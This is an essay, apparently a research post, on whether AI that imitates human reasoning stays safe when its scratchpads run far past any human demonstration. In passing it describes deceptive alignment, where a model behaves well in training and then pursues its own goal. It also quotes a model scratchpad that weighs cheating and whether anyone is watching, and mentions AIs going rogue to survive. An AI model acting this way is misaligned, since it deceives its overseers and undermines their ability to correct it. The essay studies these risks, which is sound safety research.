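# Imitators of human reasoning whose scratchpads run longer than any human demonstration

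## The safety claim that rests on imitating humans

Imitation learning trains a machine to act as people do by showing it records of what people did. When the records are text, the result is an imitator, a language model that has learned only to predict what a human would write next and that produces text by sampling from its predictions. Some AI safety researchers argue that a good enough imitator is safe because it does what a person would do, and people have not wiped out humanity. This argument less clearly holds when the imitator reasons for far longer than anyone in its training records did.

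Take a concrete case. A developer trains an imitator on written records of people working through problems, and no record covers more than a few days' work. The developer then hands it one hard problem and lets it write a million tokens. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 750,000 words.) Long before the end, the imitator is continuing a text longer than any in its training data. It is still predicting what a human would write next, but no human in the records was ever at that point. And a million tokens is a modest figure by 2026 standards. In September the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *OpenAI, yapay zeka modelinin 90 yıllık matematik problemini 88 saatte çözdüğünü açıkladı*, reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a 90-year-old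 question about the flow of fluids. That averages 13 million tokens per agent. (Those agents were almost certainly not pure imitators, but the scale carries over.)

In training, the model reads the beginning of a human text and assigns a probability q to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token the person wrote. Over the whole data set, this increases the sum of log q(next token | text so far). The probability of a complete text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that got every one of them right, in every context, would also produce whole texts as often as people do. To run the model, an operator has it repeatedly draw a token and append it to the text. The text so far always comes from a person during training, but more and more of it comes from the imitator in use.

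A scratchpad, which many papers call a chain of thought, is text that a model writes and reads back while it reasons. The word comes from *Show Your Work* by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), who noticed that language models did badly at tasks like adding long numbers or tracing what a program does when they had to answer in one pass. Training the models to write out the intermediate steps first greatly improved the results. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in terms of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers, and the results of late layers can get back to the early layers only as written text. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the scratchpad, which serves as working memory. *Complex Problem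 Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes, however, that this workspace grows with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

The scratchpad also makes the length problem possible, because an imitator can use it to reason for as long as the operator lets it write. Without one, the imitator does a fixed amount of computation for each token of its answer and then stops.

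### The argument, premise by premise

Let L be the length in tokens of the longest human demonstration in the training data, and T the number of tokens the imitator writes. The safety argument for the case where T is greater than L then runs:

1. People would not do the catastrophic thing (take control of humanity, say, and then let it die out).
2. The imitator matches people on the kind of data it was trained on.
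3. The match persists when the scratchpad runs past L.
4. So the imitator will not do the catastrophic thing either.

The dispute here is over premise 3, which often goes unstated. The conclusion can be false even if the first two premises are true. An imitator could copy human reasoning perfectly up to L and then behave differently, because training never scored its predictions beyond L.

Longer scratchpads also weaken premise 1 somewhat. Nobody has ever taken control of humanity, partly because nobody has been able to. The historical record shows only what people do with human abilities, and a very long scratchpad could give an imitator abilities beyond those of the people it copies. Premise 1 then depends on the claim that few people would want humanity dead even if they could bring it about. That seems right, but nobody has ever been in that position, and the claim lacks the kind of data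 that supports premise 2.

Premise 3, however, may be stronger than the conclusion requires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, argued in a December 2025 talk that imperfect generalization is not the same as catastrophic generalization. Image classifiers can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, yet still classify most new pictures reasonably well. An imitator might likewise start behaving oddly after token 300,000 without becoming dangerous. The safety claim would then need a weaker premise, but its defenders would still have to explain which kinds of odd behavior to expect at that length, and why to expect those rather than worse ones. Carlsmith also agreed with a questioner that generalization gets scarier once a system searches hard for unusual options. A system that uses a million tokens on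 one problem has plenty of room for that kind of search.

### Who makes the claim, and in what form

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind make the plainest version of this claim in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, 2025). They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human" on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so anyone who concludes that imitators would cause extinction needs a very careful argument for each step.

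Most of the paper is a reply to six such arguments, in which a subroutine inside the imitator takes control of it to serve the subroutine's own ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, argued that a model able to simulate people planning must contain the ability to plan, and that this planner would find that controlling humans serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner only outputs a plan. If the imitator uses the planner to predict how a person would make computers, the result is a prediction of what the person does, and nothing in the argument shows that any part of the imitator would carry out a plan of its own.

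Cohen and Hutter also reply to Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who worry about deceptive alignment, in which a goal-directed part of the network behaves well during training so that training leaves it alone, then pursues its own goal once people put the model to use. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a network must also contain a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the goal-directed part is useful only for approving that output, and a constant "yes" would work equally well. Training should therefore weaken the goal-directed part and reuse its parameters for better prediction. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design, and sharing parameters across the network complicates it.

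If these replies work, they support premise 2. They do much less for premise 3. Cohen and Hutter do not discuss scratchpads or long runs anywhere in the paper. They describe a network that learns from historical contexts and then predicts human actions in "arbitrary contexts", and premise 3 is tucked inside the word "arbitrary". A context made of 900,000 tokens of the imitator's own reasoning is one of those contexts. A defender could say that "advanced" covers it: a good enough imitator has learned what people are like and so knows how a person would carry on. Perhaps so. But the pressure towards human-likeness that the paper relies on comes from the training data, and the data stop at L. (Two of the six arguments, by David Krueger and Gwern Branwen, turn on how an imitator extends what it has learned.)

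Cohen had proposed a bolder plan in a 2019 forum post titled *Just Imitate Humans?*. The plan was to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio files, let them respond at the keyboard, and record everything. The next step was to find the policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything so far) that best explained what they typed, freeze it, and run a great many copies at much faster than human speed. Cohen hoped that enough of these copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and thought the scheme would be safe if the recording was long enough.

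The speed is meant to be a selling point, but it also means that the copy's history can soon become longer than the recorded one. If the recording covers a year, a copy that runs a thousand times faster than the real household passes that length in under nine hours.

In the discussion under the post, Cohen sketched a version that does not simply assume premise 3. Before each action, the system estimates how much information it would gain from seeing what the real people do. If the estimate is above a threshold δ, the people act instead. Otherwise, the system acts as it predicts they would. When the estimate is below δ, the divergence between the people's true probabilities and the system's is guaranteed to be less than δ divided by the probability the system assigns to the correct hypothesis about them. The bound is loose when that probability is small, and it holds only if the system considers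 the correct hypothesis, which in the idealised version takes unlimited computing power. Still, this is the right sort of answer, because an unfamiliar stretch of reasoning should trigger a call to the humans.

A commenter pointed out that the humans, when they arrive, cannot read everything a much faster copy has seen and written. Cohen conceded this, dropped the idea that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook, and suggested that the humans might review only the last hundred or so actions. He also agreed with the commenter that even a perfect imitator would then be imitating somebody who has amnesia between steps but can look back over earlier actions and leave notes. Such a person differs from one who has been thinking about a single problem for a year, and the case for trusting one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

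Cole Wyeth, another AI safety researcher, arrives at imitation through a thought experiment in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). If a person's brain were scanned and the scan run as a faster digital copy, the copy would normally care at least a little about the original. So a smarter agent can be aligned with a less intelligent one. Wyeth suspects that emulation is essentially the only way to achieve this, and that any AI that truly serves someone's values will have a detailed emulation of that person at its core. Nobody can yet scan a brain that well, but imitation learning could build the emulation bit by bit from behaviour. Wyeth considers alignment more tractable than its reputation suggests, because getting an imitator to generalize properly looks to him more like an ordinary machine learning problem than a philosophical puzzle.

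Wyeth is also more worried than Cohen and Hutter. He suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is *not* safe by default, and claims only that some safe algorithm should exist. He would train the imitator from scratch instead of adapting an existing large model, and would feed it recordings of the person's brain activity to make the prediction task easier. Although he is one of the strongest advocates of imitation, he treats premise 3 as an unsolved research problem. He says that running the emulation safely for a long time requires a good theory of how systems generalize while they keep learning, which he is still trying to work out. He expects a one-time copy to drift away from its original unless somebody takes countermeasures, and mentions in passing that running a copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it could drive it insane.

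In 2023 the AI company Conjecture proposed a stricter standard, which it called Cognitive Emulation. The company wants systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", not just systems that match human output. They should be made from parts that engineers understand, with as little opaque computation as possible, and their abilities should stay in a human-like range. The test is that replacing the people in any scheme with these systems should change little. An ordinary imitator, a single large network fitted to human text, fails this standard however human its writing looks.

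The extra demand matters for long scratchpads because if a system reaches its next sentence by the same steps as a person, there is some reason to expect it to continue as a person would where no data exist. There is much less reason to expect this of a system that only produces the same sentences. Conjecture published few technical details, so it is hard to judge whether anyone could build such a system. Conjecture also does not expect human thought to hold up unusually well far outside normal experience, a caution that applies to every version of the claim. It sees the benefit in people's long familiarity with the conditions where human thought works tolerably. A million tokens of unbroken reasoning may lie outside those conditions even for a perfect copy of human thought.

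### Why the argument does not cover most reasoning models

Most current reasoning models are reward-trained. They first learn to predict a vast amount of mostly human text, then go through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever text scored highly, whether or not it is human-like. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in unusual detail. The experimental model R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. Simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the requested layout, without constraining the reasoning in between. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training made the above-average attempts more likely.

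DeepSeek deliberately left human reasoning out of this stage. It argues in its paper that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples and closes off "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its scratchpads grew steadily longer because longer reasoning earned more reward. The length of an imitator's scratchpad depends instead on its model of human writing. The released model, R1, also learned from several thousand examples of more human-sounding reasoning, partly because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and then went through more reinforcement learning.

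According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), most recent work on teaching language models to reason relies on reward signals, although other leading developers have not published their methods. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a shift away from human data, because older methods shaped models almost entirely through text that people had written or judged.

For these models the safety argument fails at premise 2, whatever the length of their scratchpads, because the last stages of training did not aim at matching people. Cohen and Hutter say much the same, and contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. Developers commonly penalise a model for straying too far from the predictive model it started as. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, say that every leading language model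 relies on this penalty, but find that it cannot be trusted to control an advanced agent, so developers cannot count on it to preserve the imitator's safety. For the safety argument to apply, a developer would have to leave out the reward training altogether, which Wyeth expects would make the model much less capable.

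## How long recorded human reasoning is, and how long machine scratchpads run

The safety argument is in doubt only where a scratchpad is longer than L, the length of the longest human demonstration. L could be about 2,000 tokens or about 10 million, depending on what counts as a demonstration.

The 10 million figure comes from the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of algebra whose proof fills roughly 15,000 pages, or 7.5 million words at 500 words a page. If those pages are a demonstration of human reasoning, then an imitator trained on them can write for a very long time before its scratchpad is longer than its human examples.

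Published proofs are poor demonstrations of reasoning because mathematicians leave out the approaches that failed, the weeks of being stuck and the hunches. A model trained on these proofs learns to predict the next step in a finished argument. But a scratchpad is written before the proof is found, when the next step is often a mistake or a decision to give up and try something else.

The proof also took about a hundred authors several decades. The safety argument is that an imitator does what *a person* would do, and no single person produced this proof. The argument could be rebuilt around communities, since they haven't wiped out humanity either, but an imitator writing alone has no referees or rivals to stop it going wrong.

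A researcher's notebooks avoid both problems. A scientist who writes 500 words a day, 250 days a year, for 30 years would produce 5 million tokens, dead ends included. But most of the thinking happened between the entries. If Monday's entry ends with a failed calculation and Tuesday's begins with a new idea, the notebooks omit whatever happened overnight. An imitator trained on them has to produce Tuesday's idea straight after Monday's failure. The notebooks are therefore closer to 7,500 loosely connected demonstrations of about 670 tokens each than to one demonstration of 5 million.

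Psychologists can nearly close these gaps by asking people to think aloud. In the experiment behind *An fMRI dataset of verbalized spontaneous thought with annotated transcripts*, 118 people lay in a brain scanner and spoke their thoughts continuously for ten minutes. The transcripts have a timestamp for every word, so even the pauses are on record. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, one session comes to about 2,000 tokens. (These people were letting their minds wander. Someone working on a hard problem might say less.)

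A scratchpad is one author's unfinished thinking, written without a break. The comparable human record is the longest text in which one person wrote down their thinking as it happened and left out little that was relevant. L is small on this strict definition. A defender of imitation could call it too strict, because a model learns from all its data at once and might combine short think-aloud records with long books to work out what a very long think-aloud record would look like. That may be true, but it is a claim about how the model generalizes, which is the subject of premise 3, so it can't also be used to decide where the human data stop.

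Training can shrink L further. A language model processes text in a window of limited length, so developers cut longer documents into pieces that fit. If the window holds 2,048 tokens, the model never learns to predict from more context than that.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, offered $1.2 million for long records of human thought. It mainly wanted to find out whether language models become easier to understand if they learn to write out their thoughts. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and wrote the announcement, also mentioned alignment schemes in which an AI's thoughts are "locally human-esque", so that developers can train them against the thoughts of real people. He had little hope for such schemes but still wanted evidence.

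The records were to be text adventures, in which a dungeon master invents and describes a world and a player types what the main character does. One complete story was a "run", and one round of play was a "step". MIRI told its writers that each step began with the dungeon master's thoughts, followed by the prompt that the player sees, the player's action, and an outcome that worked the action into the story. Writers could also add short notes after the prompt and after the action. The thoughts had to be the ones that led to the prompt, not an explanation added later. They covered what would follow in the fictional world, what the player was probably wondering, and which facts the story must not contradict later.

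MIRI wanted about 1,000 steps per run, and later told writers that a few hundred would be enough. With about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story in each step, a full run would be 300,000 words, or 400,000 tokens. MIRI guessed that a skilled author would need two months to write one. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs, and $1 million to anyone who could organise the production of a hundred more.

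One researcher immediately objected to the length, arguing that many short, varied runs would train language models better than a few enormous ones. Models of the time could take in only about 2,048 tokens at once. MIRI's side replied that long stories are easier to write, step for step, than short ones, and that it would pay in proportion for shorter runs that were complete. MIRI planned to have the model predict each thought from "some suffix window" of the story so far, meaning only its most recent part. So even a perfect 400,000-token run might not have given the model a demonstration of that length.

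In January 2022 MIRI accepted the first partial run. It had 266 steps and earned its team $5,320, at $20 a step. At the project's average that is about 80,000 words, or just over 100,000 tokens, and the team was still adding to it. In March 2023 MIRI ended the $20,000 prizes and set the rate for new runs at $10 a step. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project in May 2024. (One project page dates the closure to May 2023, which must be a slip, since the same page records the end of recruitment in October 2023.)

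MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the reasons. MIRI had hoped to get a new type of data set and to find somebody who could build an organisation to produce it without much oversight, but neither hope worked out. The field had also changed, and a data set that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. MIRI did not say how many runs its writers had finished, so the project's final yield is unclear.

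A finished run would have come closer to the strict definition than a notebook does, but teams could write runs together. In MIRI's own sample, two authors took turns, so the person who wrote a thought never wrote the prompt that followed from it. MIRI's time estimate of two months also suggests that even a record made specially to show thought leaves much of it out. Two months is about 42 working days, so an author would produce around 7,000 words a day, or 15 words a minute. Someone who types at 40 words a minute would therefore spend well over half the day not typing, presumably because they were thinking.

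### How long a person would need for a million tokens

At 40 words a minute for eight hours, a person types about 19,000 words a day, or roughly 25,000 tokens. Typing a million tokens would therefore take about 39 days, with no pause to think, read back or correct anything. It would take around 105 working days, or five months, at the pace MIRI expected of its authors. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day could reach a million tokens in eleven days.

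A million-token human demonstration is possible. At MIRI's original rate of $20 for a step of about 400 tokens, it would cost $50,000, which is not very expensive for an AI company. Getting enough demonstrations would be harder. A single record shows what one person did on one problem, and an imitator needs many records to learn what people tend to do after 900,000 tokens. The people would also have to be good at the sort of problem the imitator will face, and willing to spend months writing down their thoughts, including when they are confused.

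Human demonstrations soon become impractical as scratchpads get longer. Typing ten million tokens would take a person more than a year without a day off, or about four working years at the Visible Thoughts pace. A developer can simply run the imitator ten times as long to get ten times as much text, but a human demonstration of that length would also take ten times as long to write.

### How long machine scratchpads run

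Everyday scratchpads are still short. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 4,600 tokens per answer on a 2026 American mathematics contest at a low effort setting and 11,400 at a high one. Human contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, enough to type about 640 tokens. The model writes up to 18 times as much, but a person could type an 11,400-token answer in an afternoon.

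Research models reason for much longer. An experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that this model thought for hours, whereas o1 had thought for seconds and Deep Research for minutes. OpenAI later said that it was training a model to think continuously for many hours and stay confident in its conclusions.

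The best public evidence of the length of one model's reasoning comes from May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model wrote "hundreds of pages" before reaching its proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Three hundred pages of 500 words would be 200,000 tokens, or eight days of typing. The exact length is not public because OpenAI released only an abridged scratchpad. The outside mathematicians who checked the proof also saw only an edited version.

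Later figures are bigger and harder to interpret. Finding all ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* took tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's public prices. An average of $200 per result probably means millions of tokens each, but OpenAI did not give a count or say how many separate attempts the figure covers. An unreleased Claude model wrote 31 million tokens while improving a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. A person would need more than three years to type that much, but Claude split the work over two sessions and shared part of it among about 60 subagents, which are copies that each take on a piece of the job.

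These totals have the same defect as the 15,000 pages on finite simple groups, in that many authors produced them. The clearest case is the Navier–Stokes run, which averaged 13 million tokens per agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the proof came from a swarm working in parallel, not from one model reasoning at length. People also intervened during the run. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes moving agents over from other problems, giving them the solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and using the company's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. OpenAI also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

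Thirteen million tokens in 88 hours is about 41 tokens a second, a believable speed for one model writing almost without a break. So the average agent may well have written for three and a half days. But it may never have read all 13 million tokens as a single scratchpad. Agents on long jobs commonly replace older text with a summary once it outgrows the context window, so the model continues from a text far shorter than the one it has written. For these agents, T (the total written) overstates how far the model's context is from anything in its training data, although the model wrote the summaries too.

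Timings for single attempts are a better guide. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports tests of five models on 68 open problems, with each attempt allowed up to 72 hours of working time and $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, after 15 and 16 hours. At 41 tokens a second, 15 hours of nonstop writing would produce about 2.2 million tokens. The true figure is probably lower, since the model also had to run software and check its proofs.

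There therefore seems to be good evidence for single scratchpads of a few hundred thousand tokens, and runs of a million or more are likely. Both are far longer than the ten-minute think-aloud session. The unit-distance scratchpad was perhaps twice as long as the first run MIRI accepted and half as long as the run MIRI hoped for. The models were trained with rewards, so their scratchpad lengths show how long developers are willing to let a model write, but not how a pure imitator would behave at that length.

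### Why the length of a proof is a different measure

The most striking numbers in the news are usually the lengths of finished products, which are a poor guide to the length of the reasoning. The unit distance proof, for example, took up 18 pages, while the scratchpad took up hundreds. A later version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, ran to 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI explains that most of those lines prove from scratch a deep result that the 18-page paper could cite.

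OpenAI's 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound runs to 1,147 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean version has about a million lines. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published roughly 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude, for the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Anthropic says dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, including about 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate.

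Those line counts give a minimum for how much text people or machines wrote. They don't measure how long any one agent reasoned, or whether a person might have reasoned the same way. They can also make machines look further ahead of people than they are. In pages of ordinary prose, the human proof about finite simple groups is still 13 times as long as the Yang–Mills proof. Machines are far ahead in continuous records of thinking, where the unit-distance scratchpad was roughly a hundred times as long as a ten-minute think-aloud transcript.

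## What "human-like" means where no human has written

Premise 3 is that the imitator continues to match people past L. But there is no human text past L, so the premise can be read in at least four ways, and an imitator could satisfy some of these readings and fail others.

### Four readings

The most literal reading is about frequencies. Take all the human texts there are, and count how often each token follows each opening. The human probability of token x after opening h is the number of texts that begin with h and then x, divided by the number that begin with h. An imitator is human-like on this reading if its probabilities agree with those ratios. Past L both counts are zero and the ratio is 0/0, so the imitator's probabilities are neither right nor wrong. (Long openings almost never repeat, so nobody computes the ratio directly below L either. But there a developer can keep some human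 texts out of training and check how much probability the model gives them. Past L there is nothing to keep out.)

It is better to define "human-like" counterfactually, by what a particular person would write about a given problem, under given working conditions, if they had the time. An imitator has whole-scratchpad human-likeness if it produces each complete text about as often as that person would. What the person would write is still well defined at a million tokens, although they would need about five months to write each sample.

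The answer depends heavily on the working conditions, such as whether the person goes home at night or can ask a colleague. *Against mimicry*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, addresses part of this problem by imagining that the person operates the AI by remote control, so that their outputs have the same format as the AI's. The person will still know things that the AI doesn't, but the AI can make its best prediction from what it has. For a scratchpad, this means putting someone at a keyboard and recording only what they type. Even this reading fails when the scratchpad is long enough. At the pace MIRI expected of its authors, 100 million tokens would take 42 years, and no real person could supply the text for the 1,000 years of imitation that Wyeth mentions.

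A scratchpad is stepwise human-like if, at every point, a person shown the text so far and asked to continue it might well write the same next token. This is close to what training measures, except that in training a human wrote the preceding text.

Under the last reading, a scratchpad is human-like if its reasoning has the traits that stop people from causing catastrophes, whatever the text looks like. These traits include caring whether others live, getting tired, and settling for a plan that is good enough. Cohen and Hutter rely on traits of this kind when they describe human planning as "a bit lazy" and contrast it with optimal planning, which would use every resource within reach. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen expected imitation to produce a planner that is weak, conservative, lazy and wary of having a large impact, because people are like that.

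### Cases where the readings disagree

Suppose someone gives you 5,000 pages of a stranger's notes on an unsolved problem and asks you to write the next sentence. Reading all 2.5 million or so words at 250 words a minute would take just over four weeks of full-time work. You would probably skim, read the last dozen pages carefully, and write a sentence that fits them. The stranger would write a different one, because they remember why they dropped the approach on page 900 and which result they never fully trusted.

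Both continuations are human, but an imitator that copies the newcomer at every step produces text that no single person would write, because each token comes from someone seeing the notes for the first time. A mistake on page 900 could go uncorrected through page 5,000, because none of the newcomers reads that far back.

If the imitator matched the author's probabilities exactly at each step, it would also match them over whole scratchpads, and this gap would close. But stepwise human-likeness requires only tokens that a person might well write, which is a much weaker condition.

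To see how much weaker, imagine that a person working on a hard problem has a 1% chance of giving up on any given page. A page on which they carry on is then completely ordinary. But the chance of carrying on for 5,000 pages in a row is 0.99 to the power 5,000, or about 1 in 10^22. A scratchpad whose author never gives up, wanders off the subject or complains of being tired could therefore pass as human on every page and be nothing like a human text as a whole. (An imitator with exactly the right probabilities would quit as often as people do. An error of one percentage point per page is enough to remove quitting altogether.)

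Human-like traits can also survive in reasoning that doesn't read like human writing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese while doing ordinary mathematics. A talk by Joe Carlsmith included a stranger scratchpad, in which a model considers whether to cheat on a task while repeating phrases like "they parted disclaim marinade". No person writes like that, and Carlsmith thought it reasonable to get the impression of an alien mind that might betray you. But the model is considering whether to give a false answer and whether anyone is watching, which are familiar human concerns.

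Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, observes that misbehaving AIs have so far mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as being helpful, finishing the task or surviving. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal. This evidence comes from reward-trained models rather than pure imitators, but it suggests that odd prose is not a reliable sign of odd aims. Familiar aims can still lead to bad behaviour, as when a person lies to pass a test.

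### Which reading each premise needs

Premise 1, that people would not do the catastrophic thing, must be read counterfactually once T is greater than L. It has to be true of people who have been reasoning in writing for that long, not just of people in general. Premise 2, that the imitator matches people on the kind of data it was trained on, only has to hold as a claim about frequencies, which a developer can test.

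Premise 3 can't be about how often humans write such text, because no human has written a scratchpad that long. Stepwise human-likeness is too weak for the premise, because the relay team and the tireless author both meet that standard. That leaves the counterfactual reading or the one based on traits. The usual argument therefore changes what it means by "human-like" partway through, because the evidence for premise 2 is about frequencies, while premise 3 extends a different kind of match.

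The simplest repair is to base the whole argument on traits. People have traits that prevent catastrophe, the imitator shows those traits up to L, and it keeps them beyond L. These premises are enough for the conclusion, so an imitator could be safe even if it wrote in a bizarre style or solved problems in an order no person would choose.

The drawback is that training scores only next-token prediction, so the imitator learns a trait only as far as it helps with that. Ordinary motives probably help, because they affect what people write on almost every page. But a limit like giving up after four months can't help predict records that cover a few days. So I expect an imitator's motives to persist past L better than its limits.

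In a comment under his 2019 post, Cohen argued that a good predictor would immediately rule out the hypothesis that people are dangerously powerful planners, because the recorded people never take over the world or do anything like it. That seems right for planners whose ambition would show up within L. But the argument doesn't rule out a planner that behaves like a person for a few days and then fails to stop. A commenter replied with a related worry that a neural network might first learn planning in general and only later add the human restrictions, "warts and all", which would leave a dangerous period in between.

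Carlsmith would shorten the list of traits considerably. He thinks safety depends mostly on an AI rejecting certain actions, like resisting shutdown, and that its motives for rejecting them need not be especially human-like. He may be right, but this does little to support the argument for imitation, which rests on our long experience of people. Carlsmith accepts that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case.

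### The robot that always fails

In his essay, Christiano attacks the idea of a "best" imitation. He considers a copycat, an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its great advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". You can be confident that it won't scheme to take over the world unless you would in its place. This rules out most catastrophes in a simple, robust and easily understood way.

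He first answers some objections that are less serious than they look. The remote-control set-up specifies what it means for a person to be in the AI's situation. If the person is bad at the task, the copycat can imitate a person who has help from another AI. And if predicting people seems a roundabout way to solve a problem, the predictor can use ordinary AI methods. For example, a planning algorithm may help it predict which plan a person will follow.

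His serious objection is that a machine can surpass people in many respects and still be unable to match them in others. Most realistic systems will therefore be unable to copy people exactly at anything complicated, so how they fall short matters a great deal.

Suppose a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds, and it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

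If we score the robot as training scores a language model, its average score is

0.95 × log q(fast success) + 0.05 × log q(failure),

where q is the probability that the robot gives to each outcome. The first term is terrible whatever the robot does, because it can't stack quickly. The second term is highest when the robot fails every time. Slow success earns nothing, since the person never does it. So the best imitation of somebody who nearly always succeeds is a robot that always fails. Christiano points out that other natural measures give the same result, including the probability that the robot and the person do the same thing, and the difficulty of telling them apart.

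The user actually wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that there is no guarantee the copycat will do only what you would do, and that we wouldn't want such a guarantee anyway. The system can't meet its objective, so its behavior depends on how it approximates that objective.

The obvious alternative is to have the AI maximise something. It could work out what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Christiano thinks this approach is sensible and the only one researchers really understand, but it has its own dangers, and he still wanted to try to fix direct imitation. The argument for imitators also no longer applies, because a system that maximises a score is not designed to match people.

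An imitator seems likely to fall short on long scratchpads. Suppose three people in ten solve a certain problem after five months, when something they noticed in the first week suddenly fits a result from the last. An imitator that can't make this connection may still be able to write convincing false starts, confusion and resignation. Perhaps it could also solve the problem by checking 50,000 cases one at a time, but no person would do that, so it wouldn't count as good imitation, and the imitator would match people most closely by failing like the other seven.

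A language model differs somewhat from the robot because it learns one token at a time and can't adopt failing at everything as a single strategy. When the person in a record has the right idea, training rewards the model according to the probability it gave that idea. But if the model can't tell which of a thousand plausible ideas is right, it does best by spreading its probability over all of them. When it runs, it will then usually draw a wrong one. The result looks much like the robot's long series of human-sounding ideas that don't work.

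Some copied failures, such as giving up, are harmless. But people also talk themselves into false conclusions, and an imitator that copies this could be completely confident in one by token 900,000. Training gives no score past L to favour one kind of failure over another, so the imitator carries over whatever balance between them it learned on shorter texts.

Cohen did not see why a good approximation to optimal prediction would go wrong in this way. He agreed that an imitator can fail like the robot if it has too little data or approximates prediction badly. Otherwise, he argued, it will learn every human ability that it "can" learn. He called wanting the blocks stacked by any means just a wish for a safe and more capable AI, which would be better than imitation but which nobody has found.

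I think Cohen is right about the second point. The first helps less, because the imitator has no examples to learn from past L. He also cites a formal result that a predictor that considers the true hypothesis will, with enough data, get arbitrarily close to the true probabilities, even for events well into the future. That would cover long scratchpads if real training were close enough to the ideal.

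In later work, Cohen and colleagues argue that an ideal predictor in an unfamiliar setting gives some probability to actions the person would be very unlikely to take, because it can't yet rule them out. They are concerned that an agent trained with rewards will find and exploit these actions. A pure imitator doesn't seek them out, but it samples from the same probabilities. They suggest replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that uncertainty about whether the person would take an action counts against it.

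### Whether people are safe at that length

Even a perfect imitation is only as safe as the person it imitates. A commenter on Cohen's 2019 post argued that people are reasonably benign when they have little power over others, but quickly stop being so in unusual cases. The commenter expected a group of imitators with a lot of computing power to become a clique hostile to actual humans.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, shared the concern and has discussed it as "human safety problems". Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. In a sufficiently novel situation, people's values may give essentially random answers. There may also be wrong but extremely persuasive arguments, which would mislead a person roughly as a doctored picture misleads an image classifier.

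A scratchpad of a million tokens seems likely to contain such arguments, because the writer reads little except their own reasoning and has months to build on it, with nobody around to tell them it has gone strange. This is a problem for premise 1, and making the imitation more accurate doesn't help.

One reply is that people's reasoning and intuition check each other. Explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, and when a theory recommends something monstrous, most people feel that it is wrong. Wei Dai agrees that the two can check each other, but notes that both can be wrong in the same direction, or that people can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He mentions cults and Nazism as possible examples of people exploiting these weaknesses in others. Intuitions also come from a narrow range of experience, so they may not help with a question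 that nobody has faced before.

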